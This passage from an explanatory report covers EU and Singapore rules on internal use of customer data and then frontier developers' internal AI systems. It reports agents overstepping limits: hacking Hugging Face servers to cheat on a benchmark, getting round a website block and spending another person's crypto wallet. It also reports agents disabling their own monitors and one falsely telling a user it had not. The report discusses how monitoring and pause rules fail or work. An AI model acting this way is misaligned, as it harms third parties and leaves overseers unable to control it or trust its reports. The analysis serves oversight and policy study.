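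The company also needs a legal basis, and would probably choose "legitimate interests". The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together national privacy regulators, sets out the test in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI*. The organisation must have a legitimate interest, the processing must be necessary for it, and the rights and interests of the people concerned must not override it. The same test applies to data a company already holds. Keeping customers is a legitimate interest, but it is harder to show that processing the chats is necessary if billing records and fault reports predict which customers will leave nearly as well.

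The company must tell customers about the new purpose before using their data for it, and Ana can object. An objection usually leads to another weighing of interests, but her right to object to direct marketing is absolute and covers related profiling. Because the score is meant to help decide who gets a sales call, she can stop the company from scoring her for that purpose.

The GDPR treats research more leniently. It presumes that using personal data for scientific research is compatible with the purpose the data was collected for, if suitable safeguards are in place, and its recitals include privately funded research. A broadband company's study of how people describe technical faults might qualify, but a sales model probably would not, since otherwise nearly any business analysis could count as science.

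Employees have the same basic rights as customers, and national law or collective agreements can add more. If the company uses the transcripts to rate support workers, those workers can ask to see the data about them. The company can rarely rely on their consent, since workers may not feel free to refuse their employer.

A further rule restricts decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. Deciding whether to offer someone a discount is unlikely to qualify, but refusing them a contract might. The rule can still apply when a person makes the final decision. In a 2023 ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it.

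### What the digital omnibus would change

The digital omnibus is a package of amendments to EU digital laws that the European Commission proposed in November 2025. The amendments to the AI Act are in force, but those to the GDPR are still under negotiation. One of the proposed GDPR amendments, Article 88c, would have confirmed that companies can rely on legitimate interests to train, test and validate AI, as Loyens & Loeff's *The Digital Omnibus* explains.

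Member states opposed this in April 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In September, an industry letter published by the Hungarian trade association IVSZ, *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026), objected that the latest draft mentioned the idea only in a recital, an explanatory passage, which left businesses uncertain. By then a new draft was circulating that put the rule back into the GDPR as Article 88bis. ETUCE, a federation of education unions, criticised the leaked text in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026). On 21 October the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, adopted a position that includes the rule. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026). The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February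 2027, so the text may still change.

Cornelißen's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) describes the article as writing existing practice into law. AI developers often rely on legitimate interests already, though lawyers dispute whether they can. In Cornelißen's reading, companies would not need consent to develop or run AI, but would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. The privacy campaign group noyb sees a much larger change. It argues in *AI* (2026) that the article would presume that a company's interest prevails, even for chats that people wrote decades ago, and that the article's safeguards merely repeat duties companies already have.

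noyb seem right about the safeguards. On the balancing test Cornelißen's reading is more convincing, because the article refers to the existing legal basis, and balancing is part of that basis. Regulators might still hesitate to rule against a use that the law specifically endorses. For the broadband company the gain would be modest, since few people doubt that keeping customers is a legitimate interest. It would still have to show that it needs the chats, that Ana's interests do not outweigh its own, and that prediction is compatible with support. The article also applies to AI in general, so the company would gain nothing by keeping the model internal.

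The disclosure view does appear in the Council's proposal on sensitive data. The GDPR forbids the use of health information unless a specific exception applies. Cornelißen reports that the Council would tolerate such information when it gets into training data incidentally. A company that found any would have to delete it or, if that were technically impossible, keep it out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. Sensitive data that couldn't be deleted could thus stay in the model as long as it wasn't disclosed. That is a reasonable fallback for stray remarks in a huge collection of text, but it suits the broadband model badly, because the mention of a hospital may help raise Ana's score.

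Other changes could matter more to employees. The Commission wanted to widen the definition of scientific research and change the rule on automated decisions, but the Council's first compromise dropped both, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Council would make it easier to refuse unfounded or excessive requests for one's own data. According to Turki's *Geplante Änderungen der DSGVO* (2026), a European Trade Union Institute study concluded that the Commission's proposal would weaken workers' data rights. Turki also notes that Uber drivers have used requests for their own data to defend their rights at work.

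### Singapore's middle course

Singapore's Personal Data Protection Act normally requires consent, but since 2021 it has had an exception for "business improvement". An organisation can use personal data it already holds to improve its products or processes, to learn about customers' behaviour and preferences, or to personalise what it offers. The exception applies only if the organisation cannot reasonably achieve the purpose without data that identifies individuals, and a reasonable person would consider the use appropriate.

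The exception's list of purposes covers a model that predicts which customers will leave, so the dispute would be about the conditions. The company can probably train the model on chats with the names removed, and if so, the exception doesn't allow it to train on named ones. But it needs to know who Ana is to score and call her. A reasonable person might accept a call offering a discount but object if the company used the mention of a hospital to judge how desperate she was.

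Singapore's law is stricter here than Virginia's research clause, which doesn't require the use to be appropriate from anyone's point of view. It is more lenient than the GDPR, because Ana can't veto a use that meets both conditions. Companies therefore don't have to seek consent from two million people. But the company itself first decides what a reasonable person would think, and customers who never hear of the model are unlikely to challenge its decision.

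### Are the exemptions justified?

The argument for exempting internal use is that the company already has the chats. Sending them to an analytics firm would create another copy that thieves could steal and give the data to a business with its own plans for it. An exemption that covers only internal use gives the company a reason to analyze the chats itself.

Some internal research also helps the people whose data it uses. Virginia's list includes product recalls and the repair of technical errors alongside internal research, and a manufacturer looking for a dangerous fault should read every complaint. Asking permission could also distort the results, because customers who agree are probably more content than those who ignore the request. A study of volunteers could therefore miss the angriest people, whose complaints matter most.

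But a model also produces information that nobody disclosed. Ana never told the company how likely she was to leave, and she may not know herself. Suppose the company offers discounts only to customers the model scores as likely to leave. If Ana has no other provider to switch to, her score is low and she pays full price. The score is correct, and the company profits from using it. The incentive premise fails here because the customer bears the cost.

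Scale changes what "already holding" the data means. A support worker who read 40 chats a day, 225 days a year, would need about 220 years to read two million. Before the model existed, the company held Ana's remark about the hospital only in a file that nobody was likely to open again. In the DOGE litigation, the panel in the three-agency case had found it significant that each person's information was one row among millions, but the full Fourth Circuit saw no reason why invading the privacy of millions of people should be better than invading the privacy of one.

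Training can also put the chats themselves into the model. Carlini and colleagues showed in 2021 that GPT-2, an early language model, could reproduce hundreds of passages from its training data word for word, including names and phone numbers. The risk is small if the broadband model produces only a score, and larger if the company trains a language model to answer questions about the chats. An employee with no access to the transcripts might then get Ana's message out of it. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* points out that there is no obvious way to extract one person's contribution from a trained model, so the right to object is of little help by this stage. Regulators can order a company to delete the whole model, which works best while the model is still in one place. The US Federal Trade Commission gave such an order in 2021 to Everalbum, a photo storage company that had trained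 face recognition on its users' pictures.

The argument for an exemption is therefore strongest when the results are never applied to the individuals, as in a search for faulty routers, and weak when the company uses the data to score them. Virginia's wording doesn't make this distinction, and it also allows internal research to develop products. A company that runs a public chatbot could argue that training its next model on users' conversations is internal research. The conversations would stay on its servers, but the company could release the model to millions of people.

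## Internal systems at frontier developers, and the incidents of 2026

Frontier developers often use AI internally that is more capable and less restricted than anything they sell. The company knows the employees who run these systems and controls the computers the models run on, so it should be able to trace a problem to someone and switch the model off. This makes the users and reversibility premises look strong, but when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's servers in July 2026, knowing the staff and controlling the model helped much less than those premises suggest.

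### Why developers restrict internal systems less

Kwon and Casper write that the systems a developer uses internally have weaker safeguards, wider access and higher-stakes tasks than those it sells. A developer has ordinary reasons to want each of these.

Safeguards get in the way of legitimate work. Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how much it could help a hacker, and it can't learn this from a model that refuses. Developers therefore keep "helpful-only" versions, trained to comply with any request. Outsiders have the same problem. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models and datasets, was investigating a break-in and gave its attack logs to commercial frontier models. The models' safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, according to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026).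 The company switched to a model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines.

Customers reach a model through an interface that limits and logs what they do, whereas employees may be able to rewrite its standing instructions, connect it to internal tools or let it call other models. This wider access makes an agent more useful. Claude could find the flag that was crashing Anthropic's training jobs only because an engineer had given it access to the cluster. Kwon and Casper warn that an employee with such wide access could also cause a system to do harm, deliberately or through a badly written prompt.

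Developers give internal systems higher-stakes tasks because expert labour is scarce and rivals are close behind. A company's best model may be most valuable doing work that the company would never let a customer's chatbot do, such as running experiments for the next model. Some of this work also involves data that no customer could get. Kwon and Casper quote Elon Musk saying that Grok, the model from his company xAI, would read every post and watch every video on his social network, more than 100 million a day, to decide what to show people.

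Each of the three differences makes the others more dangerous. A helpful-only model that can only write text needs a person to carry out anything harmful it suggests, but one that has a computing cluster and a difficult goal can act without a person.

### The Hugging Face incident

The break-in that Hugging Face was investigating began with a test at OpenAI. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. It has 898 tasks, and an agent passes one by breaking into a program and retrieving a hidden string called a flag. The agents worked in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access. OpenAI had turned off the filters that stop its public models from attempting cyberattacks to measure the models' full capabilities.

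Two models took part. The main one was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. OpenAI describes it in a technical report as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it was already selling, and says it trained the research model partly for persistence and for working with other agents. The second model was GPT-5.6 Sol, with reduced safeguards.

In May, during training, an agent that needed a file it couldn't reach left a note on a shared internal server, asking whether any other agent had it. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the server became an unauthorised message board. By 26 May agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the server. An internal team saw some of this at the time. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, and the staff on call decided that the test did not need to stop. On 4 July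 the agents' heavy use crashed the server. Responders found that an agent had created an administrator account. They rebuilt the server and let testing resume on 7 July. The leaders of that response did not realise how much the agents had been communicating.

By 8 July agents were back on the internet with a new message board. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research later studied what happened next. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe working at OpenAI's premises for six days in total. In a summary of the findings, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July, and that 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for roughly 5% of the activity.

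The agents were trying to cheat. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. They found login details that some of its users had exposed online and used them, along with weaknesses in its systems, to gain access. Between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 production servers, obtained credentials and some internal data, and copied four private code repositories. They also used public login details for four accounts on four other services.

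Much of this effort did not even help the agents cheat. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), most agents already had their flags through a shortcut. After reading the ExploitGym paper, however, they believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags, which OpenAI's version did not do. One agent wrote in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized", then returned to the goal of finding a solution.

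Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July OpenAI received an alert about unusual activity on its internal systems, where agents were gaining administrator control of a research cluster. On 20 July, nine days after the agents first broke into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and connected the agents to the attack. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July.

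### Known users and a model the company can switch off

Few people used the main model, OpenAI knew who they were, and none of them asked it to attack Hugging Face. The users premise was therefore true, but it made almost no difference. Having few, known users protects against misuse, because an employee who asks a model to plan a cyberattack can lose a job or go to prison. It offers little protection against misalignment, because those penalties don't apply to an agent, and vetting the person who started a task doesn't show what the agent will do after four days of failing to solve it.

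Tracing an agent's actions could be harder than tracing an employee's. Until early July, many of OpenAI's research workloads were designed to use the same login for the shared server, so it was impossible to tell from the login alone which agent had done what.

OpenAI's control over the model did help, because it had no customers to warn and no released copies to recall. By 23 July it had shut down nearly all work with that family of models, and on 25 July it stopped training and running the main one. It moved the weights into restricted storage. But it did not find and shut down the last copy in the family until 29 July, nine days after linking its agents to the attack.

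Undoing what the agents had done was harder. The first clean-up, in early July, wiped the message board and closed the routes that OpenAI knew about. Agents found new ones within days, partly because their training had already rewarded similar behaviour. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found keys and code that earlier agents had left behind, and used them to regain administrator access. OpenAI also could not use its control of the model to restore the privacy of Hugging Face's data, some of which a GPT-5.6 Sol agent had copied into a public dataset. Hugging Face had to rebuild servers and replace credentials, and it reported the attack to the police.

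Reversal also depends on noticing the problem. OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time from late May, and it had at least three chances to see that it should: the internal team's observations, the alert on 27 June and the crash on 4 July.

### Would OpenAI's public safeguards have caught it?

OpenAI found that the safeguards it uses for customers would have detected the behaviour. The filters on its public models would have flagged the ExploitGym work as unsafe. In preliminary experiments, the instructions and software that surround the models in Codex, its coding product, cut their tendency to attack outside infrastructure more than a hundredfold. Codex also has an optional mode in which a second model reviews risky actions before the agent takes them, and this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked.

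The finding about filters is the least informative because ExploitGym tasks involve attacking software, so a cyberattack filter would have flagged even an agent that was doing what OpenAI wanted. The reviewer is more relevant because it evaluates individual actions and can distinguish an attack on the assigned program from an attack on another company.

The hundredfold drop is impressive, but it might not have been enough with this many agents. If it applied equally to the 700 that joined the attack, about seven would still have taken part. A single agent found the 14 Hugging Face logins and shared them with the others. OpenAI also ran these checks itself, after the event, and its agreement with METR and Redwood excluded the effectiveness of safeguards from their investigation.

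If OpenAI is even roughly right, though, GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to attack a third party's servers when a customer used it than when OpenAI tested it. This is the opposite of what we would expect if internal use were the low-risk case.

OpenAI has since extended its AI monitors, which read its agents' written reasoning and actions, to the training and testing of its frontier models. It had previously used them mainly for internal coding. The most serious alerts now go to staff at any hour, and OpenAI expects them to pause the work if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false. The company estimates that the new monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

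Better detection alone would not have been enough, since people investigated the June alert and the July crash and still let testing continue. The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the monitors. It puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to keep a test running when the danger is still uncertain and stopping would delay the company's work.

OpenAI has also isolated its sandboxes more strictly and now tests the alignment of models that it uses only internally. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company has blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation. The changes slowed its work. In August, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in an interview quoted on the blog thezvi that the company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks and was holding back a larger run until it had new safeguards.

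### Other cases at OpenAI and Anthropic

By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of agents misbehaving. Most took place in May or June, and the company did not find or disclose them until months later. Until then, an outside organisation whose systems an agent had entered might not have known to check them. In one case, a government website refused an internal model's request for hospital statistics. The model got round the block and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds, although its reasoning repeatedly questioned whether this was ethical. The AI that graded the task marked some of the resulting answers correct. In another case, a model from the GPT-5.6 Sol family found someone else's cryptocurrency wallet and paid for something with it, after reasoning that the funds were "effectively abandoned". Kanchwala's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Rolls Out Formal Reporting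 Framework* reports that six cases OpenAI published in September came from the training and testing of unreleased models, and included hiding errors and misusing credentials.

On 20 October OpenAI described two cases from routine coding work. On 3 October an agent running on GPT-6.1 Sol was repairing a testing system when it switched off automatic alerts to the security team. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), someone had earlier told the agent not to send messages while it searched the company's chat history, and it took this as a reason to silence the alerts. Three days later an agent running on GPT-6 Astra removed a program's monitor while copying code from another project, then told the user it had not. OpenAI said this might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI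 agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other agents launch software with monitoring off.

Anthropic has made similar disclosures. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the company reported three cases in which its models hacked outside companies during tests, and blamed a contractor, Irregular, for wrongly giving the models internet access. Anthropic also describes misbehaviour in its system cards, the documents it publishes about its models. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* takes 21 incidents from recent cards, 13 of which involve one model, Claude Mythos Preview. METR excludes tests designed to provoke misbehaviour.

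### The case for the developers

Most of these cases come from training or testing, and testing is partly meant to find dangerous behaviour. OpenAI lowered the safeguards on purpose, because a thief who stole the model's weights could run the model without OpenAI's filters, and the company needs to know what it could do in that case. The episode also exposed flaws in other companies' software, which OpenAI reported so they could be fixed. The model that did most of the damage never reached a customer, and OpenAI has learned things about long-running agents that it might otherwise have discovered after a release.

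The direct harm was also limited. OpenAI's customers lost no data, and Hugging Face found no tampering with the models and datasets that its users share. According to Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*, Hugging Face reported in its later post-mortem that the agents had compromised customer-facing data only in five datasets containing test solutions.

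This is a good argument for turning off the filters during a test, but it does not justify the weak containment around the test. A model without filters needs closer monitoring and stricter isolation than one with them, yet OpenAI was monitoring the reasoning of its everyday coding agents more than that of agents it had told to hack. Also, no one at Hugging Face agreed to take part in the experiment.

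The harm was small partly because the agents were only looking for answers to a test. Along the way, they obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production databases and internal messaging. Agents with a different goal, or a person directing them, could have done far more harm with the same access. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". How much weight to give the defence also matters for legislation, because some frontier AI laws exclude testing.

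### Does this happen in ordinary internal work?

The Hugging Face incident is weak evidence about everyday use. The agents ran without cyber filters on a task that rewarded hacking, and many of them were given a problem that none of OpenAI's models had solved. OpenAI also let some of them reason for far longer than its public products allow, and found that agents were more likely to join the message board the longer they worked. An agent that fixes a script for an engineer rarely works under all these conditions.

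The October cases matter more here, although they did much less damage. The tasks were routine, and nobody was testing the agents' ability to attack anything. Both agents considered whether to preserve the monitoring, then read an ordinary instruction as permission to weaken it. Thezvi recounts that earlier, in July, OpenAI paused the internal deployment of a model that had worked around its restrictions to finish tasks, and built new safeguards.

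OpenAI's monitoring of internal coding in early 2026 provides the closest thing to a rate of misbehaviour. Over about five months, its monitor reviewed tens of millions of agent runs. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many because staff were trying to provoke misbehaviour, and none reached the highest level, according to AINews. If there were 20 million runs and each alert came from a different run, that is one alert per 20,000 runs.

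This suggests that serious misbehaviour was rare in ordinary coding at the time, but the figure includes only what the monitor caught, so it leaves out any agent that removed its monitor. It also predates the models involved in the October cases. At a company that runs tens of thousands of agents, even a low rate can produce an incident every few days.

The published incidents can't be used to calculate a better rate, because nobody outside the companies knows how many runs they came from and the companies choose which cases to publish. OpenAI's agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German-language coding wiki, and the company did not disclose this until outside researchers and Reuters reported it. It then explained that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared", according to Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*. Other researchers traced the agents to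 at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report.

Comparing companies by their number of published cases would also be misleading, because a developer that never looked for cases would have none to publish. OpenAI found many of its cases by searching old records after July, so its longer list may partly reflect a more thorough search.

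## AI that helps build the next AI

Unlike a council that uses AI to write up its meetings, a frontier developer might end up with better AI through its internal use, because building better models is part of the work it gives its models. Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI models to build better AI models, which then do the same. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry and was the main reason AI had advanced much faster since about the summer.

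The argument that this makes internal use dangerous has five steps:

1. Models do a growing share of AI research.
2. Their help makes AI progress faster.
3. Faster progress produces models that can do more of the research.
4. The people and institutions that check the models do not speed up to match.
5. A misaligned model doing this research could pass its flaws on to the models it helps build.

Developers publish figures on how much of the research their models do. METR has measured faster progress at one developer, but researchers dispute how much of the speedup AI caused. The other steps are mostly inferences, supported by a few incidents and experiments.

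### How much of the work models do

By Anthropic's count, Claude led 26% of the company's research in August 2026, but that figure depends on how Anthropic classifies its own tasks. Code is easier to count, and between April and June the average contributor at Anthropic merged eight times as much of it per day as in 2021–2024, up from 2.5 times in late 2025 and 5.8 times in early 2026. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimated how much extra research this represents, giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute.

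Eight times the code isn't eight times the research, because researchers also plan experiments, interpret results and talk to one another. Kwa uses a standard formula from economics, the Cobb-Douglas production function:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

Here β is the share of researchers' time spent coding before AI. Kwa assumes it was half, and that AI helps only with coding. Each researcher's output then rises by a factor of 8^0.5, or about 2.8. The result barely changes if extra code is a somewhat better or worse substitute for other work than the formula assumes.

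Kwa's estimate changes more if the code is padded. In a METR experiment, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, eight times as many lines amounts to only 4.4 times as much code after adjusting for padding, and Kwa's estimate falls to around 2. Researchers may also use AI to write code they would not have bothered to write by hand. For example, Kwa's colleagues at METR have redone a project's entire statistical analysis for a single sanity check.

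Asking the researchers is simpler but less reliable. In March 2026, Anthropic's staff reported a median fourfold gain in their own output. But in METR's 2025 trial, open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. A new randomised trial would be better, but METR found that too many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Those who refuse are probably the ones AI helps most, so the trial would underestimate the gain.

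### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR also tried to measure progress directly. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free for the work.

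The main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement was that progress had been "around twice" as fast, but it said it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

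The estimate of 1.9 depends on how one analyses the benchmarks. Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR suggests that the 1.4 figure may be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, in which case 1.9 is probably too high. Another possibility is that other developers tune their models more closely to benchmarks, in which case 1.9 may still be right for Anthropic.

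METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but thought other causes had mattered more in late 2025. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) notes that METR lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and that much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers.

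Outsiders cannot check most of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose where they depended on redacted material. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, writes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that the redactions cover METR's reasons for thinking AI is now the main cause. The full evidence might not settle the matter, since METR found that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

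### How much of the speed-up did AI cause?

In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) accepts that progress sped up but attributes less than half of the acceleration to AI. Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI helps them produce more ideas, the company has good reason to give them more compute, and some of the speed-up then comes from that compute. Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45. Tripling labour alone makes progress 1.8 times as fast, while tripling both makes it three times as fast.

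Part of this disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic added the compute only because AI had made its researchers more productive, one could credit AI with the whole speed-up. But the distinction matters for policy, because if Tadepalli is right, limits on research compute would slow progress more than METR's account suggests.

The blogger nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, suspects that Anthropic's progress sped up in late 2025 because it was catching up with something OpenAI had already done. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's speed-up was of a similar size. Nobody credited coding agents with the 2024 speed-up, because agents were not yet good enough. This is compatible with METR's view that other causes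 mattered in late 2025. It remains unclear why progress stayed fast in 2026.

Another possibility is that Anthropic made one large jump with Claude Mythos and has since sped up more modestly. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's graph and found that such a jump, followed by progress at 1.63 times the earlier pace, fits the data quite well.

Progress at Anthropic has probably sped up, and AI probably caused some of the speedup, since it was doing so much of the work. The public evidence doesn't establish that AI caused most of it.

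### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. As Cotra summarises it, the company meets the threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and can plausibly attribute this to AI. Anthropic first said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November 2026, the company said it had done so. It based this on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

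Anthropic had been more cautious in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's public risk report said AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but said that exceeding two was plausible. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private report's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

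An estimate with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 can't show whether the true figure is above or below two. This is a good reason for the policy to count expected progress as well, since a company that waited for clear proof could be well past the threshold by the time it had any.

### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI has published a different measure. In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next piece of a text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. Perplexity converts that loss into roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between, so lower is better.

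In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released these figures for 13 models going back to GPT-3.5. He conceded that the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed this (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

OpenAI tested all 13 models on the same sample of its own code, which it had kept out of training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that the logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell by about 2% a year and then by about 14%. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the compute and data used in training, would have suggested a slowdown.

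The steep part covers less than a year, and it doesn't show what caused the change. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once. The timing fits, since OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described Spud, a model from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, much of the drop was a one-off and owed little to AI systems doing research.

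Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that loss also leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a difference due largely to reinforcement learning. Conversely, ECI and another capability index, MCI, show no break in trend to match the drop in loss. METR's tentative explanation, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

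The sevenfold faster fall in loss is some evidence that progress sped up in 2026, but it doesn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. The evidence is independent because it comes from a second company and uses a measure that doesn't depend on benchmarks.

### Bottlenecks in the loop

Progress can keep accelerating only if each improvement in the models speeds up the next one. Claude's rising share of research shows that better models do more of the work, but not that the process can sustain itself.

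Compute is the most obvious limit. Suppose a new model takes 12 months, with eight spent on researchers' work and four on waiting for experiments and training runs. If each new model doubles the researchers' speed, successive models take 12, 8, 6 and 5 months. A model always takes at least four months, however fast the researchers become, so progress never exceeds three times its original pace.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that METR's result rules out the strictest versions of this objection. If waiting had taken up more than half of the 12 months, no increase in the researchers' speed could have doubled the pace. Davidson still thinks compute could become a bottleneck later, and that the benefits of some algorithms might appear only in larger training runs. This argument also depends on faster research work having caused the doubling. If extra compute caused much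 of it, as Tadepalli believes, the limit could be closer than Davidson thinks. METR found no obvious bottleneck for the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

Ideas also get harder to find, which Cotra takes into account when estimating how much AI must already be helping if METR is right. Suppose better algorithms and more training compute contribute equally to progress. To double overall progress while compute grows as before, algorithms must improve three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally for finding better algorithms, labour must then speed up ninefold, because the rate of improvement rises only with the square root of labour. Cotra's range for the labour speedup is four to nine times, rising to perhaps ten because the easy ideas are found first.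 Informal reports from Anthropic staff suggest a gain of about 12 times.

Kwa's estimate from the code count was only 2.8. The two estimates could be compatible if AI helps a lot with work other than coding, or if its help grew quickly after June. Alternatively, METR may have overestimated AI's contribution. The exponents in these formulas are guesses, so the calculations are more useful for showing what each claim implies than for choosing between them.

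Another objection is that better scores don't necessarily mean better research. Benchmarks mostly contain well-specified tasks, while a researcher also has to decide which problem is worth solving. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up the execution of engineering work more than research judgement. Epoch AI found no acceleration on one of its four capability measures. That measure gives models only five attempts and no external tools. Recent training has not focused on those conditions, so some of the gains on other measures may be specific to what developers train for.

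This objection is weaker for AI research than for many other fields. Models improve fastest at tasks where success is easy to check, and it is easy to check whether a new training method lowers the loss or whether a failing computing job now runs. The choice of a research direction is harder to score, so people may be needed for that longer.

### One forecast

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, based on METR's report, that AI alone has raised the pace of progress to 1.7 times its historical level. Three months earlier, they had put the chance of this happening by November below 4%, even in their most aggressive model. They all now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, roughly meaning AI so good that a company would rather rely on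 it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

Their full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median date of February 2027, while extending the trend in staff's self-reported gains gives mid-2028. They wrote the forecast quickly and warn that it may contain modelling errors, though they doubt these would change the main conclusion.

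METR's assessment influenced the forecast more than any other source, so the forecast doesn't independently confirm it. A reader who thinks AI has raised the pace to 1.3 times, or that extra compute explains most of the change, should expect a later date. Still, when METR's figures came out, the group had to revise its forecasts towards faster progress, although critics had often thought them too aggressive already.

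### The internal-public gap

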